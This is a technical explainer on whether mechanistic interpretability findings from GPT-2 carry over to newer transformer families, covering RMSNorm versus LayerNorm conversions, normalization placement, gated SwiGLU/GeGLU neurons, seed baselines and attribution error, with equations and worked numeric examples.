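# Do mechanistic findings survive changes in normalization, activation function and gating?

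## The parts that differ between models, and the claim that findings carry over

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes and which of its parts do the computing. It mostly studies transformer language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for every possible next token. Much of the early detailed work was on GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, or on small models built like it. Since then, developers have kept the transformer's overall design but changed most of its parts. Current open models mostly use a different normalization formula and a different kind of feed-forward layer, and in many of them several attention heads share some of their weights. Whether an explanation worked out on GPT-2 still holds in such a model depends on how these changes affect the computation.

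### One layer, part by part

A transformer keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position ($d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2). The vector starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer computes an update from it and adds that update to it. After the last layer, a final normalization and a matrix multiplication turn the vector into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

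Each layer has two sub-layers. The first, attention, moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each position's vector. The score for positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ with the key at $j$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. GPT-2 uses multi-head attention, in which every head has its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory while the model generates text.

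The second sub-layer, the MLP, works on each position separately. GPT-2's version is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\text{GELU}(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. A neuron here is one row of $W_1$, which fixes what the neuron responds to, together with one column of $W_2$, which fixes what it adds to the stream. GELU is close to $z$ for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones, so a neuron mostly pushes in one direction or stays quiet.

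Most newer models use a gated MLP. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* writes out the usual version, SwiGLU, for a Llama-style model (*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026)):

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\,], \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

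The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. SiLU and GELU have nearly the same shape (0.73 and 0.84 at $z=1$, −0.27 and −0.16 at $z=-1$), and GeGLU is the same design with GELU in the gate. Adding the product changes a neuron more than switching between these activation functions. A gated neuron's activation depends on two directions in the residual stream, and because the value along the second can be negative, the neuron can add its output vector with either sign.

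Gating also changes the number of neurons. An ungated MLP of the usual width $4d$ has two matrices, with $8d^2$ weights in total. A gated MLP has three matrices, so it has the same number of weights at width $\tfrac{8}{3}d$. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 models follow this rule (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025, *2 OLMo 2 Furious*). At $d=4096$ they have 11,008 neurons per layer, where an ungated layer would have 16,384.

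Normalization keeps the numbers that enter these sub-layers at a steady scale. The two formulas in use are

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j x_j^2+\epsilon}},$$

with $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ the mean and variance of the vector's own entries, $g$ a learned gain, $b$ a learned bias and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take the vector (4, 2, 0, 2) and leave out gain and bias. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 2, and returns about (1.41, 0, −1.41, 0). RMSNorm divides by 2.45 and returns (1.63, 0.82, 0, 0.82). On a vector whose mean is already zero the two agree, which is why converting one into the other turns out to be easier than the example suggests. A small trap for anyone who reads weights directly: Gemma 2 stores $\gamma$ and applies $1+\gamma$ as its gain,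 as *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) records.

Where the normalization sits matters as well. With $M$ for either sub-layer, the main placements are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{post-norm:} \quad & y = \text{Norm}(x + M(x)) \\
\text{pre-norm:} \quad & y = x + M(\text{Norm}(x)) \\
\text{sandwich norm:} \quad & y = x + \text{Norm}(M(\text{Norm}(x))) \\
\text{output only:} \quad & y = x + \text{Norm}(M(x))
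\end{aligned}$$

Post-norm, which the original transformer used, rescales the residual stream itself at every step. The other three normalize only what a sub-layer reads from the stream or writes to it. QK-norm is a separate addition inside attention that normalizes queries and keys before their dot product. The score becomes $\text{Norm}(q_i)\cdot\text{Norm}(k_j)/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, so it cannot grow simply because the vectors are long.

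Post-norm fell out of favour because it is hard to train. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, and the post-norm model diverged while the pre-norm model did not. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters under three placements. The variance of the residual stream stayed roughly constant with depth under post-norm, grew exponentially under pre-norm once training was under way, and grew about linearly under sandwich norm. The growth under pre-norm is a drawback because the next normalization divides each write by the scale of the residual stream, so a write of a given size has less effect in a late layer than in an early one.

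Papers name normalization placements inconsistently. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) uses "post-norm" for the output half of a sandwich, which differs from the original post-norm. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reprints GPT-2-style code that normalizes a sub-layer's input, next to a comment that calls it "post-LayerNorm". Kim and colleagues and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) both class OLMo 2 with Gemma 2 as a sandwich model. Walsh and colleagues, who developed OLMo 2, state that it normalizes outputs *instead of* inputs, and their description is the better guide.

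One more choice concerns the order of the two sub-layers. In a sequential layer the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. In the parallel design both read the same input, and *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) gives the formula as

$$y = x + \text{Attn}(\text{LN}_1(x)) + \text{FF}(\text{LN}_2(x)),$$

where FF is the MLP. The motive was speed, a gain of about 15% in throughput in an earlier codebase. For interpretability it means that no MLP can use what attention has fetched in the same layer. A computation that goes from a head to a neuron can fit inside one GPT-2 layer and needs two layers in a parallel model.

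### Which family uses which parts

The table below lists the design choices in seven model families. The GPT-2 entries draw on the comparison in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), and on *Scavenging Hyena* (2024) for the order of the sub-layers. Pythia is a suite of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes the models in detail, including the configuration file.

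*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) does not name its normalization when describing the architecture, but refers back to earlier Llama models. The normalization entry for Llama 3 therefore follows *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), which specifies RMSNorm on inputs. In the OLMo 2 report, the formula for the MLP step uses the layer's original input where a sequential layer would use the stream after attention. Taken literally, this describes a parallel layer, but the report does not list that among its design changes, so "sequential" is the likelier reading. The remaining entries follow Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) and Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which mostly lists departures from Gemma 2. "Rotary" means that the model encodes position by rotating queries and keys; GPT-2 instead adds a learned position vector to the stream.

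| Family | Normalization | MLP | Attention and positions | Sub-layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm, pre-norm | GELU | Multi-head; learned positions | Sequential |
| Pythia | LayerNorm, pre-norm | GELU | Multi-head; rotary on a quarter of each head's dimensions | Parallel |
| Llama 3 | RMSNorm, pre-norm | SwiGLU | Grouped-query; rotary | Sequential |
| Qwen2.5 | RMSNorm, pre-norm | SwiGLU | Grouped-query, with biases on queries, keys and values; rotary | Sequential |
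| Gemma 2 | RMSNorm, sandwich | GeGLU | Grouped-query, local and global layers alternating, capped scores; rotary | Sequential |
| Gemma 3 | RMSNorm, sandwich, QK-norm | GeGLU | Grouped-query, five local layers per global one; rotary | Sequential |
| OLMo 2 | RMSNorm, output only, QK-norm | SwiGLU | Multi-head (7B, 13B) or grouped-query (32B); rotary | Sequential |

No two rows differ only in the normalization formula, or only in gating. GPT-2 and Llama 3 differ in normalization, MLP, attention type and position encoding, as well as in training data, tokenizer and size. Several things also change at once within a single family. Google's first *Gemma* (2024) normalized inputs only. Gemma 2 introduced sandwich norm, but it also changed the attention and added layers, and its two smaller models were trained to imitate a larger one.

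Comparisons of released families are therefore more informative when a finding carries over than when it doesn't. *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum* (2026) developed a method on Pythia for deciding which parts of a model to store at higher numerical precision, then tried it on Qwen2.5. The advantage reappeared, so it cannot depend on parallel layers, LayerNorm or an ungated MLP, since Qwen2.5 has none of them. If the method had failed, any of half a dozen differences between the models could have been the reason, and the comparison could not have shown which.

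### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers describe a network's internals in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a property of the input, such as the text being in French. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. In an ablation, they remove its output or replace it with an average, and see what the model can no longer do. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", copy one activation from the first run into the second, and check whether the prediction moves from Rome towards Paris.

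In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that different neural networks learn the same features and circuits. Their evidence came largely from the early layers of vision models, and they treated the claim as open. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could hope for a "periodic table of visual features." If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year" (both quoted in Trott, 2025, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*).

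Models keep changing, and analyzing a circuit by hand is slow. An explanation of GPT-2 is of little use for understanding a current model unless some of it transfers. Automated methods weaken this argument somewhat, because researchers could run an efficient circuit-finding tool on every new model. Trott considers this objection and answers that researchers would still want to know what makes two models alike, if only to make sense of the many results.

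Two models with the same architecture can differ substantially if they are trained from different seeds. The seed is a number that fixes the random initial weights and the random order of the training data. Any test of universality therefore needs a seed baseline, which is the difference between two models that have the same architecture but different seeds. Only a difference larger than this baseline counts as an effect of architecture.

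Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Universality* why comparisons between architectures need a baseline from models that differ only in seed. They compared a Pythia model with Mamba, a language model without attention, by extracting features from both and matching each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely. The average correlation was 0.681. Matching the Pythia model to another Pythia model trained from a different seed gave only 0.725, so changing the architecture lowered the average by about 0.04 more than changing the seed did.

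Baselines from repeated training runs are scarce. Biderman and colleagues decided against training repeated copies of the Pythia suite because 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. Extra seeds later became available for Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters. Most released model families have only one training run per size, so nobody outside the developer can tell how much a second run would differ.

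### What it means for a finding to survive

"The same circuit" can mean that two models show the same phenomenon, that they use the same algorithm to produce it, or that the algorithm is in the same place in both networks. A finding can survive in one of these senses but fail in another.

If a text mentions a rare name, "Ottoline Varga", and "Ottoline" appears again some paragraphs later, language models predict "Varga" next. This behaviour is the phenomenon. In the standard account, the algorithm uses two attention heads. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of "Varga" is marked "preceded by Ottoline". A head in a later layer, the induction head, attends from the second "Ottoline" to the position with that mark and copies the token there. The location is the particular layers and heads that do this in a given model.

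Location is the least likely of the three to carry over, since a retrained model may use other layers for the same two steps. The algorithm can also change while the behaviour stays the same. For example, GPT-2 adds position vectors to its residual stream, so a pair of heads could in principle solve the task by looking up the earlier position of "Ottoline" and then attending one place to its right. A rotary model has no such vectors in its stream, so its heads can't use them this way. The phenomenon itself might also weaken or vanish. A paper that reports "the circuit replicates" may have checked only one of the three.

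Trott makes finer distinctions, using five axes of correspondence based partly on how neuroscientists match cell types between brains. Two circuits may correspond in function (they meet the same functional definition), development (they form at a similar point in training), position (they sit at a similar absolute or relative depth), relation (they connect to other components in the same way) or configuration (they occupy a similar region of the space of weights). Position is equivalent to location in the three levels. Relation is close to algorithm, because how components connect is a large part of how a computation works. Function falls somewhere between phenomenon and algorithm, depending on how strictly one defines it. Development and configuration have no counterpart among the three levels, and nobody could check development for most released models, since that requires copies saved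 during training.

*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott) gives the example of a researcher who finds "noun phrase heads" at heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in a small Pythia model. Heads within a layer have no meaningful order, so retraining could put the same function in any other heads in that layer. Position therefore cannot mean the exact head number. Layers do run in sequence, so one might expect some regularity in which layer the function appears.

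To see how much regularity there is, Trott studied one of the simplest components of a language model, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one before it. The study tested nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters) on English stories, at 16 points in training. Trott scored each head by the share of a token's attention that goes to the previous token, averaged over every token in a sentence except the first.

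In all four sizes, 1-back attention emerged around training step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variance in each model's strongest head, though the larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. Training curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between sizes. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because any two curves that rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly.

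The layer in which the heads formed was much less regular. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers but little other pattern. Unlike the timing result, the layer result changed when Trott measured 1-back attention in another way. Trott also recorded only where the heads attend and did not ablate any of them, so the study does not show whether they do the same job in each model.

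All 36 models share Pythia's LayerNorm, GELU and parallel layers, so the experiment provides a baseline for how one component varies with seed and size, but doesn't yet show what changing those parts would do. Still, if a new seed alone can move a head this simple from one layer to the next, then finding a head known from GPT-2 one layer away from its expected place in Llama 3 is very weak evidence that RMSNorm or SwiGLU moved it.

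## What the equations settle before any experiment

A trained model is a fixed formula, so algebra can show whether a model built from other parts could compute the same thing. In a pre-norm transformer, LayerNorm and RMSNorm can each be converted into the other with at most one extra dimension in the residual stream. There is no such conversion between gated and ungated layers. The placement of the normalization also affects which decompositions of a model's output are exact.

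### What folds into the weights

Subtracting a vector's mean is a linear operation. In matrix form it multiplies $x$ by $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of $d$ ones. Write $s(v)=\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_j v_j^2+\epsilon}$ for the scale of a vector. LayerNorm is then

$$\text{LN}(x) = g \odot \frac{Cx}{s(Cx)} + b,$$

which is RMSNorm applied to the centred vector, plus a bias. In a pre-norm model the next step is always a linear layer, with some weight matrix $W$ and bias $c$. Multiplying out gives

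$$W\,\text{LN}(x)+c = \big(W\,\text{diag}(g)\big)\,\frac{Cx}{s(Cx)} + \big(Wb+c\big).$$

Folding removes a normalization's gain $g$ and bias $b$ by replacing the next linear layer's weights $W$ with $W\,\text{diag}(g)$ and its bias $c$ with $Wb+c$. Engineers also use this step when they compress models. For example, *GLF-Q* (2026) applies these formulas to vision transformers. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed tokens and to compute logits. Folding the final gain changes only the matrix used for logits, so the folded model has to store two matrices.

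The division, however, cannot be replaced by a fixed matrix, because $s(Cx)$ depends on $x$ and changes from token to token. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm*, contrast this with batch normalization, an older method common in vision networks. Batch normalization divides by averages gathered during training. These are constant once training ends, so the whole operation can be folded into the weights.

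### Turning a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model

The mean subtraction can move too, though in the other direction, into the weights that write to the stream. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers*, start from the fact that adding the same number to all $d$ entries of a vector leaves its LayerNorm unchanged. In a pre-norm model, every sub-layer and the final logit computation see the stream only through a LayerNorm. The stream's mean therefore has no effect on anything, and one can remove it at the source. The conversion takes three steps:

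1. Centre the token embeddings and position vectors, so that the stream starts with mean zero.
2. In each attention and MLP sub-layer, replace the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ by $C\,W_{\text{out}}$ and the output bias $b_{\text{out}}$ by $C\,b_{\text{out}}$.
3. Replace every LayerNorm by an RMSNorm, with the same $\epsilon$.

The outputs stay the same. Suppose the converted model's stream before some sub-layer is $Cx$, where $x$ is the original stream. RMSNorm of $Cx$ equals LayerNorm of $x$, so the sub-layer receives the same input and computes the same queries, attention weights and neuron activations as in the original model. Where the original writes a vector $m$, the converted model writes $Cm$. The new stream is $Cx+Cm=C(x+m)$, which is again the centred original stream, so the same argument applies to the next sub-layer.

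Leaving out gain, bias and $\epsilon$, RMSNorm gives the same output as LayerNorm if every vector summed into its input is centred first. For example, let $x=(3,1,-1,5)$. The mean is 2, so the centred vector is $(1,-1,-3,3)$, with root mean square $\sqrt5\approx2.24$. LayerNorm divides the centred vector by this and gives about $(0.45,-0.45,-1.34,1.34)$. RMSNorm divides the original vector by its own root mean square, 3, and gives about $(1,0.33,-0.33,1.67)$. Suppose $x$ is the sum of an embedding $(1,1,0,2)$ and one attention head's output $(2,0,-1,3)$. Centring each separately gives $(0,0,-1,1)$ and $(1,-1,-2,2)$, which add up to $(1,-1,-3,3)$. Applying RMSNorm to this sum gives the same output as applying LayerNorm to $x$.

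For a given set of trained weights, the conversion preserves everything at the levels of phenomenon, algorithm and location. An induction head in GPT-2 remains an induction head, with the same layer, head number and attention pattern. The converted model lacks only the residual stream's component along $\mathbf{1}$, which no part of the original model used.

Guo and colleagues worked out when this is possible in an arbitrary network. The test depends on what feeds each LayerNorm. Linear layers pass because one can centre their weights, and multiplication by a constant also passes. A residual addition passes if all of its branches do. A nonlinearity or a concatenation directly before the LayerNorm fails. Every LayerNorm passed in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM, OPT, Phi and the vision transformer ViT.

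Rounding makes the equality slightly inexact, because a computer's sum of centred vectors may not have a mean of exactly zero. Jiang and colleagues converted a large pretrained vision transformer and saw no change in its accuracy on the ImageNet validation images. They add that switching between two software implementations of LayerNorm may have a larger effect than the conversion.

Some interpretability work has converted LayerNorm models to RMSNorm models without drawing attention to it. TransformerLens, a library that many researchers use to load and inspect models, has a function that subtracts the mean from all weights that write to the residual stream, as documented on its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page. Anyone who studies GPT-2 with this option on and the gains and biases folded is studying an RMSNorm model.

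### The way back

Converting Llama into a LayerNorm model requires a slightly larger width. Llama's residual stream can have a nonzero mean that later layers can use, and a LayerNorm of the same width would delete it. Jiang and colleagues show that a pre-norm LayerNorm model of width $d$ has only $d-1$ usable dimensions, since the last entry of a zero-mean vector follows from the others. GPT-2 Small, with a width of 768, therefore has 767 usable dimensions. Jiang and colleagues' method for converting RMSNorm models to LayerNorm assumes that the stream already has zero mean, so it does not apply to unmodified Llama.

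A result by Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, fills the gap. They show that one can widen an RMSNorm model without changing its outputs, by multiplying the stream by a matrix $O$ whose columns have length one and are at right angles to each other. Such a matrix preserves lengths. Choose an $O$ with $d+1$ rows and $d$ columns, each column summing to zero. This is possible because the vectors with $d+1$ entries that sum to zero form a space of exactly $d$ dimensions. The widened stream $Ox$ always has mean zero, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree on it, and without gain or bias

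$$\text{LN}(Ox)=\sqrt{\tfrac{d+1}{d}}\;O\,\text{RMSNorm}(x),$$

provided that one also multiplies $\epsilon$ by $d/(d+1)$ in the new model. The matrices that read the stream can undo both the factor and the $O$. For $d=2$, the vector $(3,4)$ becomes about $(3.75,-0.49,-3.27)$, which has mean zero and still has length 5.

If a finding from GPT-2 fails in Llama, the reason cannot be that RMSNorm makes the mechanism impossible, because the wider model could contain an exact copy of it.

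### Which directions have a meaning

Moving to RMSNorm also shows how little the individual coordinates of the stream mean. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so RMSNorm without a gain treats all directions alike. In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that one can rotate the entire stream of an RMSNorm transformer by any orthogonal matrix $Q$ without changing the outputs, by rotating the embeddings and everything that writes to the stream and undoing the rotation in everything that reads from it. A LayerNorm model must first be converted to RMSNorm because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, centring singles out the direction $\mathbf{1}$. Ashkboos and colleagues used these rotations to compress both kinds of model. They converted OPT from LayerNorm to RMSNorm, left Llama 2 as it was, rotated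 each stream so that its least important directions came last, and cut those off. With up to 25% of the parameters removed, OPT 66B and Llama 2 70B each kept 99% of their zero-shot accuracy.

When comparing models, a statement such as "channel 300 of the stream is large" depends on a coordinate system that the model's input-output behaviour does not fix. A statement about a direction and which components read or write it remains true however the stream is rotated. Trained models do have unusual channels with massive activations, so training must favour particular coordinates even though the folded equations do not.

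Neurons differ from the stream because an activation function acts on each one separately, so rotating a layer of GELU neurons would change what it computes. Theus and colleagues note that reordering the neurons is the only exact symmetry there. They tried to use these symmetries to align independently trained models, so that averaging the weights of two models would give a working model. For vision transformers, reordering the stream's coordinates hardly helped, but rotating them brought a large and steady improvement. They also connected independently trained six-layer GPT-2-style models, using a version of the method that learns the alignment from the training loss. Two runs can evidently be much more alike than they appear when their streams are compared coordinate by coordinate.

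### Why training can still differ

For each LayerNorm model, some RMSNorm model computes the same function, but this equivalence doesn't guarantee that training would find it. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, notes that RMSNorm's output stays the same when the input is rescaled but changes when the input is shifted. LayerNorm's output stays the same in both cases. Moving an output weight along $\mathbf{1}$ therefore leaves the loss unchanged in a LayerNorm model, but usually changes it in a plain RMSNorm model, because the mean affects both the scale and the next layer's input. Even a converted GPT-2 could drift away from a zero-mean stream if it were trained further with ordinary RMSNorm.

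Jiang and colleagues state that the two versions may differ greatly in how fast and how stably they converge when each is trained on its own parameters. To avoid this, they kept the original LayerNorm parameters, applied every gradient update to those, and used the converted weights only to speed up the computation. The loss curves of their GPT-2 Small runs were nearly identical, as expected if the algebra and the code are right. Those runs do not test what happens to a model trained with ordinary RMSNorm, as Llama was.

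Guo and colleagues trained ordinary RMSNorm models on small tasks and found modest differences from LayerNorm. On a translation dataset, the RMSNorm model fell behind after the first 100 of 1,000 epochs. On news classification, averaged over five seeds, it was less stable during training. On images, accuracy was nearly equal, at 57.1% against 57.3% over three seeds. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model that had been pretrained with LayerNorm, the RMSNorm version did very slightly better, with a loss of 0.2526 against 0.2553. These results measure only performance, and two models can perform equally well while using quite different circuits. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) argues on theoretical and empirical grounds that removing the component along $\mathbf{1}$ is redundant. If that is right, the choice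 between the two formulas should only weakly influence what a model learns, but measuring that influence requires matched training runs.

### The division that remains

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, observes that after folding, LayerNorm and RMSNorm both reduce to the same division by the vector's scale. Because of this division, he writes, a direction in the residual stream no longer corresponds to a fixed change in the logits, and one cannot split the model cleanly into separate paths. He adds that it is unclear whether the division does useful computation of its own. These problems apply to Llama as much as to GPT-2.

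The trouble arises because all components share one scale. If a head writes a long vector, the scale rises, and the contributions of all the others shrink. Direct logit attribution gets around this by treating the scale as fixed. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare it with the exact direct effect. For a component that writes $c$ into a final stream $r$, with $W_U$ the matrix that produces the logits, the two quantities are

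$$\text{exact: } W_U\,[\text{LN}(r)-\text{LN}(r-c)], \qquad \text{approximate: } W_U\,\text{LN}_{\text{frozen}}(c),$$

where the frozen version divides $c$ by the scale of the full stream $r$.

The frozen-scale credit and the actual direct effect can even differ in sign. In the centred example, the embedding contributes $(0,0,-1,1)$ and a head contributes $(1,-1,-2,2)$. If a token's logit is the fourth entry after normalization, it is $3/\sqrt5\approx1.34$ with the head in place, and the frozen-scale method credits the head with $2/\sqrt5\approx0.89$. But without the head the scale falls to 0.71, and the embedding alone produces a logit of $1/0.71\approx1.41$. The head's actual direct effect is therefore about $-0.07$, because the head increases the scale by a slightly larger factor than it increases the fourth entry.

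The example is extreme because this head supplies most of the stream's length. A real stream combines the outputs of many components, so removing one usually changes the scale much less. Even so, Baroni and colleagues put the error in GPT-2 Small at about half the average size of the true effect.

### Placement and the sum of block outputs

Attribution methods of this kind assume that the final stream is a sum with one term per component. Let $m_l$ be what the $l$-th of $L$ sub-layers writes. In a pre-norm model,

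$$x_L = x_0 + m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_L,$$

and a single division comes after the sum, just before the logits. Sandwich norm and output-only norm give the same equation, except that each $m_l$ has already passed through its own normalization. Li and colleagues accordingly count sandwich norm as a member of the pre-norm family.

Post-norm divides the whole stream after each addition. If $s_l$ is the scale at the $l$-th normalization, and one leaves out gains, biases and centring, the final stream is

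$$x_L=\frac{x_0}{s_1s_2\cdots s_L}+\frac{m_1}{s_1s_2\cdots s_L}+\frac{m_2}{s_2\cdots s_L}+\dots+\frac{m_L}{s_L}.$$

This expression still has one term for each sub-layer, but the size of each term depends on everything written afterwards. If every sub-layer writes a vector as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each normalization divides by $\sqrt2$, and a write that passes through ten of them shrinks to 1/32 of its original length. To attribute a logit to components, a researcher would have to freeze all of these scales, whereas a pre-norm model requires freezing only one.

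Post-norm also complicates the conversion from LayerNorm to RMSNorm. The gain and bias can restore a nonzero mean to the stream, and no normalization removes it before the next sub-layer. Jiang and colleagues therefore have to keep an explicit centring step on the residual path.

None of the seven families from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 uses post-norm, so the stream can be written as a sum of block outputs in all of them. Gemma 2, however, uses sandwich norm. The outputs of a layer's attention heads add up to a vector $o$, and the stream receives $g\odot o/s(o)$, so the heads share a scale before their outputs reach the stream. If two heads write equally long vectors at right angles and a researcher ablates one, the other's contribution grows by about 41%, although its own computation has not changed. In Llama, ablating one head does not change what the others in that layer write. The neurons of a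 Gemma 2 MLP also share a scale, so ablation results from GPT-2 and Gemma 2 do not measure quite the same thing. The output gain $g$ is followed by an addition instead of a linear layer, so it cannot be folded into the next layer's weights. One therefore has to multiply a Gemma 2 neuron's output vector by $g$ before reading off what the neuron promotes.

OLMo 2 normalizes only the output of each block, so its MLP neurons read the raw residual stream. The dot product of a neuron's input weights with the stream is therefore an exact sum of contributions from earlier components, with no scale to freeze. The difficulty moves to the block's output, where all the neurons in a layer share a normalization scale, as they do in Gemma 2.

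Theus and colleagues take another common shortcut by treating an attention head as fully described by two matrix products, one of its query and key weights and one of its value and output weights. With QK-norm, the attention score also depends on the lengths of the query and key vectors, which the query-key product doesn't determine. Reading a head's attention preferences off that product is therefore an approximation in OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, which use QK-norm.

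### Gated neurons read two directions and write with either sign

An ungated GELU neuron has the activation $\text{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of a SwiGLU neuron, leaving out biases, as

$$a(x)=\text{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the normalized stream, $w_{\text{gate}}$ is a row of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ the matching row of $W_{\text{up}}$. With a gate value of 2 and an input value of $-3$, the activation is about $1.76\times(-3)\approx-5.3$, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. A GELU neuron with an input of 2 gives 1.95, and no input can take it below about $-0.17$.

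| Gate value | Input value | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 |

A strongly positive gate lets the input value through with its sign intact, a weakly negative gate reverses the sign, and a strongly negative gate blocks the value. The reversal is limited in size because SiLU never falls below about $-0.28$, but Gerstner and Schütze report clear cases of it in real models. They warn against thinking of SiLU as essentially a ReLU, which is exactly zero for negative inputs.

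A gated neuron behaves the same if the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and the output vector $w_{\text{out}}$ are flipped, because the two changes cancel. It also behaves the same if $w_{\text{in}}$ is doubled and $w_{\text{out}}$ is halved. An ungated GELU neuron has neither symmetry. The sign and size of a gated neuron's activation are therefore arbitrary until the activation is multiplied by $w_{\text{out}}$.

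For large gate values, SiLU is close to the identity: SiLU(5) is 4.97. The neuron then multiplies its two readings, $(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$. If both readings double, the activation roughly quadruples, while the activation of a GELU neuron with a large input would only double. This quadratic growth is one proposed source of massive activations. It also rules out an exact conversion of the kind that links LayerNorm and RMSNorm. The output of a GELU layer grows at most in proportion to its input, so no finite number of GELU neurons in one layer can equal a product everywhere. They can approximate one. For small values $u$ and $v$,

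$$uv\approx\frac{\text{GELU}(u{+}v)+\text{GELU}(-u{-}v)-\text{GELU}(u{-}v)-\text{GELU}(v{-}u)}{3.19},$$

which for $u=0.2$ and $v=0.3$ gives 0.058 where the true product is 0.06. What one gated neuron does could thus take a group of four in GPT-2, and a search for matching single neurons would miss the correspondence.

As with normalization, the formula doesn't determine what training does with the extra freedom. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two-layer networks in a simplified setting where a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel, governs training. Gradient descent is slow when this matrix's largest eigenvalue is many times its smallest. With $n$ random training examples of dimension $d$, that ratio was of order $n/d$ for an ungated ReLU network and $n/d^2$ for a gated one, so the gated network should learn faster. In tests that included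 GPT-2, gating sped up training but left the gap between training and test loss about the same. Comparing gated and ungated models after the same number of steps may therefore mean comparing different stages of learning.

A common way to interpret a neuron is to rank texts by its activation and look for what the top ones share. The top texts cover nearly all of a GELU neuron's strong activations, but only the positive ones for a gated neuron. The bottom texts can matter just as much for a gated neuron, because there it writes the opposite vector. The sign symmetry makes it arbitrary which of the two groups ranks at the top. Two training runs could produce the same neuron with its signs flipped, and someone comparing only the top texts would conclude that the two have nothing in common.

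Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, described in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), illustrates the problem. The paper's method splits the neuron's gate vector into several parts and finds the vocabulary tokens that match each one. Some parts matched words marking time, words of negation, and programming terms for graphical interfaces. The example texts for these parts include both positive and negative activations. Ungated neurons can also respond to several unrelated things, so gating does not explain the variety of topics. However, an ungated GELU neuron could not produce the strong activations of both signs. To interpret a neuron like this, one should look at both its most positive and its most negative activations and record the gate and input values separately, since an activation of 6 can come from a strong gate and a weak input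 or the reverse.

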